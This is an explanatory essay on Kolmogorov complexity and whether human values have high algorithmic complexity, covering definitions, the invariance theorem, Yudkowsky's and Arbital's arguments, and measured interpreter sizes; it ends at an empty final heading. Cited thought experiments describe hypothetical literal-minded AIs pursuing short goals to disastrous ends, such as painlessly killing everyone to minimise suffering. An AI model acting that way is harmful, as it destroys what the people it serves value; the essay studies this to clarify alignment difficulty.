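# Kolmogorov complexity and human values: the claim and its formal difficulties

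## What is Kolmogorov complexity?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs the object and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because a program that prints it usually has to contain the full record. The measure comes from algorithmic information theory. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have used it to claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short program specifies them. Whether this claim is well defined depends largely on details of the measure.

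Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea of Kolmogorov complexity independently in the 1960s. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) traces their separate motives to induction, information and randomness. Claude Shannon's earlier theory of information, from 1948, measures the average number of bits needed to send a message from a source whose probabilities are known. Kolmogorov thought this suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but not a novel, according to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008). Nobody has a list of all possible novels with a probability for each. The same is true of value systems, which is one reason to use a measure that applies to a single object.

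### Programs, machines and the definition

In this theory, a program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as its input. The standard machine is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing devised in 1936 as an idealised model of a person calculating on paper. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules for what to do next. Different lists of rules make different machines. Some are universal, meaning that they can reproduce what any other machine would do if they are given a description of that machine and its input. Python, C and Lisp are universal in the same sense, so readers can take "machine" to mean "programming language" throughout with little loss of accuracy.

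Now fix one universal machine, U, as the reference machine. Write |p| for the number of bits in a program p, and U(p) for what U outputs if it runs p and halts. Then for any string x,

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a reference machine U output x and halt. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) gives this definition and states two facts that cause much of the difficulty discussed later in this report. Changing the reference machine can change K(x) by up to a constant that does not depend on x, and no algorithm computes K(x) for every string x.

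K has two versions, plain and prefix. In plain complexity, the machine is given the point where the program ends, and this information doesn't count toward the program's length. In prefix complexity, the program itself must show where it ends, so no valid program is the beginning of another. Specialists often write C for the plain version and K for the prefix one. The prefix version is easier to calculate with because a program can contain two others end to end and still detect where the first finishes. With plain programs, one of the two needs extra bits to mark the boundary, as Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. For a string of n bits, the two versions differ by a term of order log n, which is tiny compared with n when n is large. Readers who only want to know whether something is roughly simple or complex can usually ignore the difference.

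The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the smallest number of bits that a program needs to produce x if it receives y as input. Kolmogorov's example was the translation of a novel, given the original. Someone who has the Russian text needs only the translator's choices to reproduce the translation, so K(translation|original) should be well below K(translation). It can never be much larger, because a program can ignore its input. K(x|x) is a small constant, the length of a program that copies its input.

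Conditional complexity also gives the rule for describing two things together. Let x* be a shortest program for x. In the prefix version,

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x*), up to an additive constant.

So the shortest description of a pair of objects, x and y, is about as long as the shortest description of x plus the shortest description of y given x. If x and y have a lot in common, this total is much less than K(x) + K(y).

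### Two strings of 65,536 bits

Binary lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, illustrates these definitions. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) presents the language and gives concrete bounds on program size. Everything in the language is a function, including the numbers. The number two, for example, is the function that takes an operation and performs it twice.

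Tromp's online note *Binary Lambda Calculus* contains a 55-bit program that outputs exactly 65,536 ones. The program starts by applying the number two to itself. In this language, applying one number to another raises the second to the power of the first, so two applied to two gives 4, 4 applied to two gives 2^4, or 16, and 16 applied to two gives 2^16, or 65,536. The program then puts a 1 at the front of the string that many times. The common compression tools gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits for the same string. Both exploit its repetition, but their formats cannot express repeated exponentiation.

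Strictly, the 55-bit program proves only that K of this string is at most 55 in Tromp's language. Any program that outputs x gives an upper bound on K(x). A shorter one might exist, and failing to find it would not prove that there is none.

The second string records 65,536 tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A program can always quote the string in full. In the plain version of Tromp's language, the instruction to copy takes 4 bits, so K is at most 65,540. A much shorter program almost certainly doesn't exist, and the proof needs only counting.

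Take strings of n bits, and ask how many of them have a program at least k bits shorter than themselves, that is, a program of at most n − k bits. There is one program of length zero (the empty string), there are two of length one, four of length two, and so on. The total number of programs of at most n − k bits is therefore

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1,

which is fewer than 2^(n−k+1). Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−k+1) strings can have a program that short. But there are 2^n strings of n bits in all. The share that can be shortened by k bits or more is thus below 2^(n−k+1)/2^n, which is 2^(1−k).

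This bound doesn't depend on the length n, and it halves with each extra bit saved. Fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by at least 10 bits, and fewer than one in 500,000 by at least 20. The coin-flip string would have to be shortened by 65,481 bits to match the string of ones. Bédard notes that the true shares are smaller than these bounds because many short programs never halt, output a string of another length, or duplicate another program's output.

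A string with no description much shorter than itself is called incompressible. Nearly all strings are incompressible, and this holds whichever reference machine one picks, because the count uses nothing about the machine except that one program has at most one output. (Which strings make up the compressible minority does depend on the machine.)

The counting bound applies to strings drawn at random, and the things people want to describe have rarely come about that way, so it doesn't show that any particular object is probably complex. Looking patternless is also weak evidence of complexity. The binary digits of π look like coin flips, but a program of fixed size generates them, and Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use them as a standard example of a simple string. To produce the first billion digits, the program also needs only the number one billion, which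 takes about 30 bits to write and a few more to mark where it ends. Human values came from evolution, upbringing and culture, so the counting bound doesn't show whether they have a short description, as the digits of π do, or lack one, as a typical sequence of coin flips does.

### From strings to functions

Values are usually modeled as a function that takes a situation or an outcome and returns a verdict. K extends fairly easily from strings to functions. K(f) is the length of the shortest single program that outputs f(x) when given x, for every x on which f is defined. Strings are a special case because, as Grünwald and Vitányi remark, a string can be treated as a function with a single value.

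If the verdicts are real numbers, a program cannot print them exactly, because most have endless digits. The remedy in Grünwald and Vitányi's definition is to let the program receive a demand for precision along with its input:

K(f) = min{|p| : |U(x, q, p) − f(x)| ≤ 1/q for every x and every q = 1, 2, 3, …}.

Here U(x, q, p) is the output of the reference machine when it runs p with input x and precision q. For example, if q is 1,000, the output must be within a thousandth of the correct value. Some functions have no program, and for those K(f) is not finite.

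Before any of this applies, someone has to choose how to encode inputs and outputs as strings. Suzuki and Wang fix an encoding for each before they define the complexity of a function. The choice matters little for whole numbers, but it matters more for outcomes because it determines which facts the program can read directly and which it must compute. A program given a list of who was hurt has less to compute than one given the positions of atoms.

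A short program can answer infinitely many cases. Tromp gives a 167-bit program that goes through the whole numbers in order and outputs 1 for each prime and 0 for everything else. The prime-testing function therefore has very low complexity, although its table of answers is infinite. We can confirm that a program outputs a given string by running it and comparing, but no finite number of comparisons can confirm that a program computes a given function on infinitely many inputs. A proof can confirm this if the function has been defined mathematically, but it is hard to see what could if the function is known only by consulting people's judgements case by case.

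A toy model of values illustrates high and low complexity. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone was hurt or lied, completely describe a situation. There are then 2^20 possible situations, and a judge who approves or disapproves of each one can be represented by a string of 1,048,576 bits. A judge who approves whenever nobody was hurt has a very short program, which reads one fact and ignores the other nineteen. If another judge decided every case by tossing a coin, the counting bound gives odds of better than 500,000 to 1 that no program for the full table is at least 20 bits shorter than the table itself. Actual people presumably fall somewhere between these two, since their reasons carry over from case to case but they also make exceptions. The range in between is enormous, and "high complexity" has to refer to some part of it.

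The literature on values uses four kinds of rule. A commuter choosing between cycling to work and taking the bus can illustrate all four.

- A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better: 10 for arriving dry and on time, 6 for arriving wet and on time, 1 for arriving dry and late.
- A preference ordering says which outcomes are at least as good as which, without numbers: dry and on time comes first, then wet and on time, then dry and late.
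- A reward function, which appears in models of choices made one after another, gives a number to each combination of state and action: 3 for cycling on a dry day, 1 for taking the bus in the rain, −2 for cycling in the rain.
- A policy says what the agent does in each situation: take the bus if it is raining, and otherwise cycle.

The definition of K(f) covers all four, including the preference ordering, which can be treated as a function that takes two outcomes and returns yes if the first is at least as good as the second, and no otherwise. However, the programs can differ in length. The commuter's policy needs only one test of the weather, while a program for the utility function has to contain three numbers and the conditions that go with them.

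## What does it mean to say that human values are complex in this sense, and why do people say it?

The claim goes back to two blog posts from late 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, from November, he imagined an Outcome Pump, a time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Someone in a wheelchair wants it to get his mother out of a burning building. The pump doesn't understand language, so he specifies the outcome as distance, with a reset becoming less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

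Besides distance, the son wanted his mother alive, unburned and not traumatised, and he would have given up the family dog for her but would rather not. Yudkowsky wrote that because a brain is finite, some finite Kolmogorov complexity is enough to describe every judgement its owner would make, but that complexity can still be large. He concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

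The story shows that one short description fails and that patching it leaves other gaps, but not that every short description fails. Yudkowsky himself compares the patches to teaching a computer arithmetic by entering one sum after another. That list never ends either, yet a program of a few lines can add any two numbers. We would expect endless exceptions whether values were complex or followed a short rule that nobody had found.

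Yudkowsky gave a more direct reason in December, in *Fake Utility Functions*. He wrote that humans have a great many values, and therefore "high Kolmogorov complexity", because evolution left the brain with "a thousand shards of desire". A mother doesn't derive her love for her daughter from some other aim. He thought a human morality wouldn't compress to a simple utility function any more than a large computer file would compress to 10 bits.

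This is good evidence against a single value from which people derive all the others, but weaker evidence that human values take a long description. A thousand drives at 20 bits each would total 20,000 bits, about a page of text. The total depends on how many bits each drive takes to define, and the post gives no estimate of that number.

Later texts apply the claim to different things. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) argues that making a superintelligent system turn out well is solvable but not simple, and recommends that such a system learn human values in detail. The *Complexity of value* page on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, defines the thesis as the claim that "human values have high Kolmogorov complexity". The thesis there is mainly about terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and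 a couple of strategic implications* (2013) extends the claim to "even idealized human preferences", meaning those that people would hold after thinking through how they judge. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) uses the looser phrase "complex and difficult to specify".

All the verdicts a person would give, the terminal values behind those verdicts, and the preferences that would survive reflection are three different things, and they could have very different complexities.

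### Wanting and predicting

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his Outcome Pump post, saying that the post concerns the algorithmic complexity of human values and that this complexity matters for what people would have to make a superintelligence want. He rejected some readers' interpretation of the post as a forecast that superintelligent machines would find human values hard to understand or predict.

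Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015), where he argued that an agent's utility function contains information that its beliefs do not. He argued that for any mind that prefers a galaxy of diverse, mostly happy beings to a galaxy of paperclips, we can describe a slightly different mind with the preference reversed, so an accurate picture of the world doesn't settle which galaxy an agent will prefer.

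An AI that already understands people may need little extra information to specify their values. Let V be human values and M the world model of an AI that predicts people well. If M has a component that predicts human verdicts, a program that is given M may only need to point to that component, so the conditional complexity K(V|M) could be small even if K(V) is large. In the paperclip example, the two minds differ by one reversed inequality, which takes about one bit to record. V itself is no simpler, and engineers would still have to make the AI act on the component.

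Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the wider case for AI risk to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Lawfare, the risk of extinction they describe depends on three open questions, one of which is how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI's goals match what people want. The complexity thesis bears on the difficulty of alignment.

### What the thesis requires

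The fullest statement of the claim is *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. LessWrong now hosts the same text, credited to Yudkowsky and other editors and last updated in April 2016. *Complexity of value* claims that if an AI cannot look at humans after its builders complete it, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data for it to do acceptably right things.

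The article derives the thesis from three propositions:

- **Intrinsic complexity.** What we want an AI to achieve consists of many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates.
- **Incompressibility.** Attempts to reduce values to one elegant principle fail, as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure did, and no simple instruction will happen to produce highly valuable outcomes either.
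- **Fragility.** Small errors in a specification lose most of the value, so an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of it, perhaps because the missing part required somebody to be conscious. This is a claim about how fast value falls away from the right specification, and it could hold for a short specification as well as a long one.

In terms of K, intrinsic complexity and the first half of incompressibility are almost the same claim, because if no simple rule generates the facts, no short program outputs them. The article supports this claim by noting that most 1,000-byte strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The second half of incompressibility is a further claim, because a simple goal that does not describe human values at all might still produce a world that people would value highly.

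The article also defines the conditions for the thesis to be true, more carefully than the slogans do. The thesis counts as true if developers using only "viable and acceptable" methods have no "reliably knowable way" to write down "object-level preferences" of "low algorithmic complexity" that would lead an AI to achieve "enough of the possible value".

To compare this with a claim about K, call a goal adequate if an AI that pursued it would achieve enough of the possible value. Let m be the complexity of the simplest adequate goal:

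m = min{K(g) : g is an adequate goal}.

If m is high, the truth condition holds, because there is no short adequate goal for anyone to know of. But it can also hold when m is low. A short adequate goal might exist that nobody can find or recognise as adequate, or that is useless in practice, like the article's hypothetical 100-state machine that finds value by re-running evolution. The truth condition is therefore weaker than the claim that every adequate goal is complex. Summaries in earlier drafts, preserved on LessWrong, make the bolder claim that no algorithmically simple object-level goal yields a future of high value.

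The complexity of human values themselves, K(V), is a third quantity. V is presumably an adequate goal, so m is at most K(V), but m could be far smaller, since a short approximation of V might also be adequate. A high K(V) therefore doesn't establish the thesis unless something like fragility rules out adequate short approximations.

The thesis covers only "object-level" goals, which directly specify what sort of world to create. A reply in the discussion under Arbital's article lists some "meta" alternatives that the thesis leaves open. One is an AI that notices ambiguities in its instructions and asks about them. Another is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Goals like these could have short programs, because the program would get the details from people instead of containing them.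 In symbols, K(V|observations of people) might be small even though K(V) is large. The article's editors add that nobody yet knows a simple rule that turns observations of humans into their true values.

How high K has to be depends on what someone uses the thesis to argue. MIRI uses it to argue that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile. That argument requires very little complexity. The chance that random coin flips produce one particular 100-bit program is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30, and 100 bits is only 12 or 13 characters of text.

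Exceeding the article's benchmarks of five lines, 1,000 bytes, or a page of Python isn't enough to make human values too complex for programmers to write by hand, because programmers write longer programs every day. If they can't write this one, the main obstacle is probably that they don't know which program to write, rather than its length. The phrase "reliably knowable" covers that difficulty however long the program is.

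### The informal arguments

Arbital's article and the LessWrong wiki both begin their case with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures and people value for their own sake. The list has 18 entries, including health and strength, truth, beauty, mutual affection, just distribution, freedom, adventure and novelty, and good reputation. Arbital's article argues that these don't reduce to one another. An agent that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom if it could make only small changes. With more power, it would produce more happiness by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness and ignoring freedom. So if we dislike that world, we don't value freedom only as a means to happiness.

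That is a reasonable test of whether one value is merely a means to another, and it is evidence against the simplest reductions. It is weaker evidence about how long a description of human values must be. The whole list is about 600 characters, or fewer than 5,000 bits in an ordinary text encoding, so any great complexity must lie in what the words mean and in how the listed values trade off against each other.

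The entries may also share much of their content, because two values can be independent as aims and still have most of their description in common. By the rule for describing two things together, a second value adds only the bits that the first doesn't already supply. Freedom and self-expression, for example, both seem to require an account of what a person is and what that person wants. A specification has to include that account only once, so the second value might add little to its length.

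The article does address what the entries mean, arguing that many of the terms probably have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones. This is the most important premise, and it is supported by an intuition. The article concedes that nobody can definitively establish the thesis without first settling what makes something valuable. The LessWrong page concedes that perhaps only some of our values are morally relevant, and that those might form a manageable set.

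In an imagined conversation meant to illustrate the intuition, someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, but each answer leaves another question open. The AI first offers a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it offers a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The person explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good.

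If that went on for long enough, it would be the right kind of evidence, because each answer would add bits that no short program could derive from the earlier answers, and those bits would add up to a high K. But the AI's confusion is stipulated in the article, not observed, and the article calls the example "very bad", though useful for intuition. A questioner may also fail to foresee an answer because it hasn't found the pattern, as someone might with the digits of π. A few rounds also add little information. If the AI can already describe the options, each choice between two of them takes one bit, so a thousand choices would fit into 125 bytes. An AI that lacked the concepts would need many more bits, but we can't tell from the conversation how often that would happen.

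The article also contrasts values with the pursuit of truth. Good reasoning about facts seems to have a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit, avoid snakes and notice plots, and the same brains later worked out general relativity. According to the article, values have no such core. An AI that learned to act well on some problems might therefore act badly on a very different one, even if its factual reasoning carried over perfectly.

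This argument is fairly convincing about facts, since people do reason successfully about things their ancestors never met, but its claim about values mostly restates the thesis. To support that claim, one would need to show that moral judgement carries over to new cases worse than factual judgement does, even allowing for the greater difficulty of marking moral judgements about new cases as right or wrong.

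I also doubt the comparison is like for like.

The simple core of factual reasoning produces no beliefs until it receives data about the world, and those beliefs can be as complex as the data. The thesis is about specifications of value that work without any further data about humans. A short specification of that kind would be like a short program that already contained general relativity and the location of every fruit tree. A short rule for learning values from people would be closer to the simple core of factual reasoning, and the thesis does not rule one out.

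Muehlhauser and Helm draw on moral philosophy and psychology. They imagine a Golem Genie, an all-powerful servant that will enforce one set of moral principles across the universe with complete literalness. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience. They argue that a similarly powerful and literal AI told to minimise human suffering would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly, and that one told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Like the Outcome Pump, these cases count against particular short rules, and Muehlhauser and Helm say they cannot show the same for every moral theory.

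For psychological evidence, they cite an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked men to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give some of them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made. A man who had picked a solemn-faced woman might, when handed a photograph of a smiling one, say he liked her smile. This suggests that people are poor at reporting what they want, which makes values hard to specify. But it doesn't show that values are complex, because even a short rule would be hard to write down if nobody could introspect on it.

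Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence from neuroscience is more relevant. The brain seems to combine habit-based and goal-based valuation, and the value it assigns to a thing shifts with a changing reference point. This is some reason to expect that a program describing people's actual choices would be long. But complicated machinery can compute a simple function, as a pocket calculator's circuits do when they add. Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that reflection might leave people with simpler values, although MIRI's 2013 list cites their chapter in support of its claim about idealised preferences.

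### Complex values and simple futures

A complex set of values doesn't have to lead to a complex future. Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong, made this point in 2010 with the example of an alien who has all the values of a typical human but also wants, far more than anything else, to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter that does nothing except experience intense pleasure. As long as he can't achieve this, he behaves much like everyone else. If he passed his values to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become rather uniform, although his values are no simpler than a human's.

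Humans might resemble the alien more than they realise. Modest resources can satisfy most of our desires, and perhaps only a few would keep growing if we had the resources of a galaxy. Suppose total value is a + b, where a is a complicated term between 0 and 100, and b is a simple term that can reach 1,000,000. An AI that maximised b alone would achieve at least 1,000,000 of a possible 1,000,100, or about 99.99 per cent. K(V) would be high because of a, but m would be low. If people could know that their values had this form, the thesis would be false by Arbital's truth condition.

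The result depends on total value being a sum. If total value is instead a × b, an AI that ignores a might leave a at zero, which would make the total zero. Dai noted this limit and left open whether human values are additive.

Simple goals can also have intricate results. The aim of winning at Go is easy to state, and people have built elaborate programs in pursuit of it. These results look complex without necessarily having high K. Given a finite list of possible outcomes and a goal, a program can score every outcome and print the best one, with a fixed rule for ties, so

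K(best outcome) ≤ K(list of outcomes) + K(goal) + a constant.

A real outcome also contains accidental details of its surroundings, such as the positions of the stars that a civilisation settles. These details can take many bits to record, but those bits describe the surroundings rather than the goal. Similarly, as the LessWrong page acknowledges, the single desire to survive produces innumerable actions and subgoals, so the variety of what people do is poor evidence that their values are complex.

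## How far can the choice of programming language change the answer?

A task that takes one line in Python can take a page in machine code, because Python already contains commands for jobs like sorting a list. K is always relative to a language, so the claim that human values have high K depends on which language is chosen. People usually reply that this choice makes only a bounded difference, which a theorem from the 1960s proves, but the bound can be larger than the complexity itself.

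### The invariance theorem

Write K_U(x) for the complexity of x on machine U, and K_W(x) for its complexity on another machine, W. According to the invariance theorem, any two reference machines U and W have a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

This result is the "fundamental theorem" of Kolmogorov (1965), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*.

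The proof is short. U is universal, so it can imitate W if it has suitable instructions. Those instructions are an interpreter, a string i with the property that U, when it runs i followed by any program p for W, outputs whatever W would output on p. Solomonoff's name for i was "translation instructions", according to Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*. Now let p be a shortest program for x on W, so that |p| = K_W(x). The combined string ip is a program for x on U, and its length is |i| + |p|. The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that, so

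K_U(x) ≤ K_W(x) + |i|.

Similarly, an interpreter j for U, written for W, gives K_W(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |j|. The constant c is the larger of |i| and |j|. If i is 900 bits long, for example, a string with a 5,000-bit program on W has a 5,900-bit program on U, and a string with a 5-billion-bit program on W also needs at most 900 more bits on U.

The input to U must mark where the interpreter ends and the program for W begins, and the method of marking affects the size of the constant. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, number all possible machines. U reads a run of zeros, then a 1, then the program, and the number of zeros determines which machine it imitates. Machine number e adds e + 1 bits, which for machine number 1,000,000 is 1,000,001 bits. They also describe a shorter code, which could write the machine number in binary with a 0 in front of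 each digit, so that the first 1 in an odd position marks the end. A million has 20 binary digits, so this code would add 41 bits. Both codes satisfy the theorem, because it requires only that the number of added bits doesn't grow with x.

The theorem also assumes that a program can include raw data with only a fixed number of extra bits, however long the data is. Stay's *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* shows that some minimal languages fail this condition. In one such language, Iota, 0 stands for the only built-in function, 1 stands for applying one expression to another, and a valid program has to form a complete tree of these applications. Too few strings qualify as programs, so the number of extra bits needed to include arbitrary data grows with the amount of data, though very slowly. Stay's count of valid programs implies about 20 extra bits for 8,000 bits of data and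 about 35 for 10 million, which is too few to matter for claims about values.

### What the theorem leaves open

The constant c is the same for every x, but it depends on the machines U and W, and it has no upper limit across all pairs of machines.

The choice of programming language does no harm when we compare strings of ever greater length. A string of n zeros has a complexity of at most about log n in every language, and a typical record of n coin flips has a complexity of about n. As n grows, the difference between them exceeds any fixed constant, so for any two languages, the coin-flip record is more complex in both once n is large enough.

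Human values, however, are a single object that doesn't get longer. For a single object, the invariance theorem has almost no content, since any two finite numbers differ by a finite amount.

We might represent a person's values as a growing string by numbering all possible situations and recording the person's verdicts on the first n of them as V_n. If the person tosses a coin in every case, K(V_n) almost certainly grows roughly in proportion to n, whatever the language. But if some finite program produces all the verdicts, as Yudkowsky's remark about finite brains implies, K(V_n) can't exceed K(n) plus a constant, because the program needs only the rule and n, and K(n) grows roughly like log n. The constant includes the complexity of the rule, but the rate of growth is the same whether the constant is 100 bits or 10 million. So we can use the results that hold for every machine to distinguish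 values that follow a finite rule from values that don't, but not to distinguish a short rule from a long one.

Bauwens and colleagues make a similar distinction for the theory as a whole. Many of its results, including the result that no algorithm computes K, still hold if K changes by a constant, but others don't. For example, on some universal machines every string has an even (plain) complexity, and on others every string has an odd one. So the question of whether the complexity of human values is even has no answer until someone picks a machine. Strictly speaking, neither does the question of whether it exceeds 8,000 bits.

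Kolmogorov thought it meaningless to ask how much information the string 0110 conveys about the string 1100, and he intended the theorem for quantities so large that the constant is negligible by comparison. To apply it to human values, we need a rough idea of how large both the constant and the complexity of those values are.

### A language in which human values take one bit

Let V be a complete specification of human values, written out as a string of bits, and suppose that its shortest program on some ordinary machine U takes 10 million bits. Two rules define a new machine, T:

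- T(0) = V
- T(1p) = U(p) for every program p.

On the input 0, T prints the specification and halts. On any input that begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as U would. T can therefore compute everything that U can, using programs one bit longer, so it is also universal and qualifies as a reference machine. But the complexity of human values on this machine, K_T(V), is one bit.

Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe the same construction for a random-looking string, whose complexity is "buried" inside the machine. They conclude that the designer of a language can give a fixed string any complexity they want.

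The choice of language can also make V more complex. For example, a machine could accept two kinds of program. If a program starts with 0, the machine runs the rest as U would, except that it never halts if U would output V. If a program starts with a thousand 1s, the machine runs the rest exactly as U would. Any program that prints V must therefore start with a thousand 1s, so K(V) is 1,000 bits higher than it was on U. For every other string, K is only one bit higher.

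The natural objection to T is that it cheats. Its designer would have to know V already, and any full description of T would have to contain V. The invariance theorem shows how much. If i is an interpreter for T written for U, then K_U(V) ≤ K_T(V) + |i|, and therefore

|i| ≥ 10,000,000 − 1.

Using T moves the information from the program into the machine, which doesn't make human values any easier to specify. This is a good reason not to use T, but the definition of K doesn't exclude it. Excluding it would require a separate account of which machines are natural, and several theorists have tried to supply one.

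Milder versions of T are in everyday use. Designers of practical languages build in what they expect programmers to want, and a call of a few characters can run thousands of lines of library code. One of Arbital's benchmarks for a simple specification is a page of Python, and what fits on that page depends partly on what people have already built into Python. No standard library defines a good human relationship, so Python is probably not much like T when it comes to values. But a language built by people for people could still favour human concepts to some degree, and the theorem doesn't limit how much.

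### Which of two goals is simpler?

Some arguments about AI depend only on which of two goals is more complex. Arbital's article compares human values with simple goals, such as making as many paperclips or diamonds as possible. According to the article, if a system that pursued real value were scarcely more complex than one that maximised diamonds, building a nice AI might not be especially hard. Someone who accepts that the number of bits is arbitrary could still hope that the choice of language doesn't change which goal is more complex.

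The choice of language can also change which goal is simpler. Suppose that on U the paperclip goal takes 500 bits and human welfare takes 8,000. If we build T with the welfare goal in place of V, welfare takes one bit and paperclips take 501. Delahaye and Zenil point out more generally that for any two strings, someone can construct a universal machine that reverses which is simpler.

The interpreters in both directions determine when a ranking is safe. Let s be the simpler goal on U and t the more complex one, and let d be the gap between them, K_U(t) − K_U(s). As before, i is an interpreter for W written for U, and j is an interpreter for U written for W. On W, the simpler goal can become more complex by at most |j| bits, and the more complex goal can become simpler by at most |i| bits:

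K_W(s) ≤ K_U(s) + |j|

K_W(t) ≥ K_U(t) − |i|.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

K_W(t) − K_W(s) ≥ d − (|i| + |j|).

So t is certain to remain the more complex goal on W if the gap d is larger than the sum of the two constants. If the gap is smaller, the order may still hold, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Tromp's 2006 paper gives one measured pair of constants. It compares his binary lambda calculus with combinatory logic, a language that has two built-in functions and builds everything else by applying them to each other. Translating a program from combinatory logic to lambda calculus adds at most 130 bits. Translating in the other direction adds at most 617 bits, a figure he states without proof. The sum is 747 bits, so if one goal is at least 748 bits more complex than another in either language, it is also more complex in the other. The 7,500-bit gap between paperclips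 and welfare in the example is far larger than that, so switching between these two languages would not change which goal is more complex.

Long programs don't make a ranking safe, because the condition depends on the difference between their lengths. A program for either goal may have to describe how to find physical objects in the world before it can define a paperclip or a person. Suppose that shared part took 5 million bits, the paperclip goal added 1,000 and the welfare goal added 8,000. The totals would differ by only 7,000 bits, so the ranking could reverse between two languages whose interpreters took 4,000 bits each, or 8,000 together.

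### How large are the constants between real languages?

Since the constant is the length of an interpreter, anyone can put an upper limit on it by writing one. Tromp has done so for several minimal languages, including Brainfuck, which has eight single-character instructions. His figures, along with two he reports from other people's work, are as follows.

| Interpreter | Written in | Bits |
|---|---|---|
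| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 130 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 232 |
| Byte-based lambda calculus | Binary lambda calculus | 355 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Combinatory logic | 617 |
| Brainfuck | Byte-based lambda calculus | 829 |
| Brainfuck | Itself | 1,269 |
| Turing machines, in Roger Penrose's encoding | Itself | 5,495 |

The length of an interpreter for a language, written in that same language, indicates how much code it takes to describe the language. This length isn't a constant in the theorem's sense, because the constant between a language and itself is zero. Tromp's universal machine takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes, and Penrose's takes more than twenty times as much.

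For Brainfuck, 829 bits is the right order of magnitude for the constant only if we measure programs in bytes. Tromp's interpreter takes a full byte for each instruction, although it uses only three of the eight bits. Three bits are enough to encode Brainfuck's eight instructions, but if we measure programs that way, this interpreter also makes every program more than twice as long. Keeping the overhead fixed would require a slightly different interpreter. The figure also doesn't apply in the other direction. Tromp left a lambda calculus interpreter in Brainfuck as an exercise for the reader, so there is no measured total for this pair of languages to compare with a gap between two goals.

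A physical processor needs a longer interpreter. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022) presents one for binary lambda calculus that runs on ordinary 64-bit PCs running Linux. The 383-byte version (3,064 bits) reads only one bit from each byte of input, which makes every program eight times as long. A second version reads all eight bits and takes 521 bytes (4,168 bits). Neither total includes the Linux code that both versions rely on for loading, input and output.

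Kolmogorov had no such measurements in 1965. He doubted that anyone could choose a single machine without being arbitrary, but he supposed that "reasonable" choices would give results differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He inferred that the complexity of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, a definite number. Experiments at Moscow State University, in which people guessed how literary texts continued, had suggested an upper limit of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character for a reader who already knows the language and style. *War and Peace* has about three million characters, so its complexity by that measure would be roughly 3 to 4 million bits. A difference of 500 bits would be less than 0.02 per cent of that, and even 30,000 bits only about 1 per cent.

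The minimal languages in the table mostly support Kolmogorov's view, but Bauwens and colleagues suggest much larger constants for practical languages. They note that an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on home computers with 32 kilobytes of memory. From this they infer, by what they call a rough analogy, constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, the size Kolmogorov hoped to avoid. Whether he was right depends on whether "reasonable" languages include those programmers use or only those logicians design to be small.

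All these figures are upper limits, and cleverer programming can lower them. The rule for describing two things together also includes a constant. In 2006 Tromp proved one half of the rule, that a pair is no more complex than the rule allows, using a program of 2,288 bits. A later version needs only 657 bits, but even that is a lot if the things being described are small. If two values each took only 100 bits to specify, we could learn little from the rule about how much they have in common.

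### When would a thousand bits matter?

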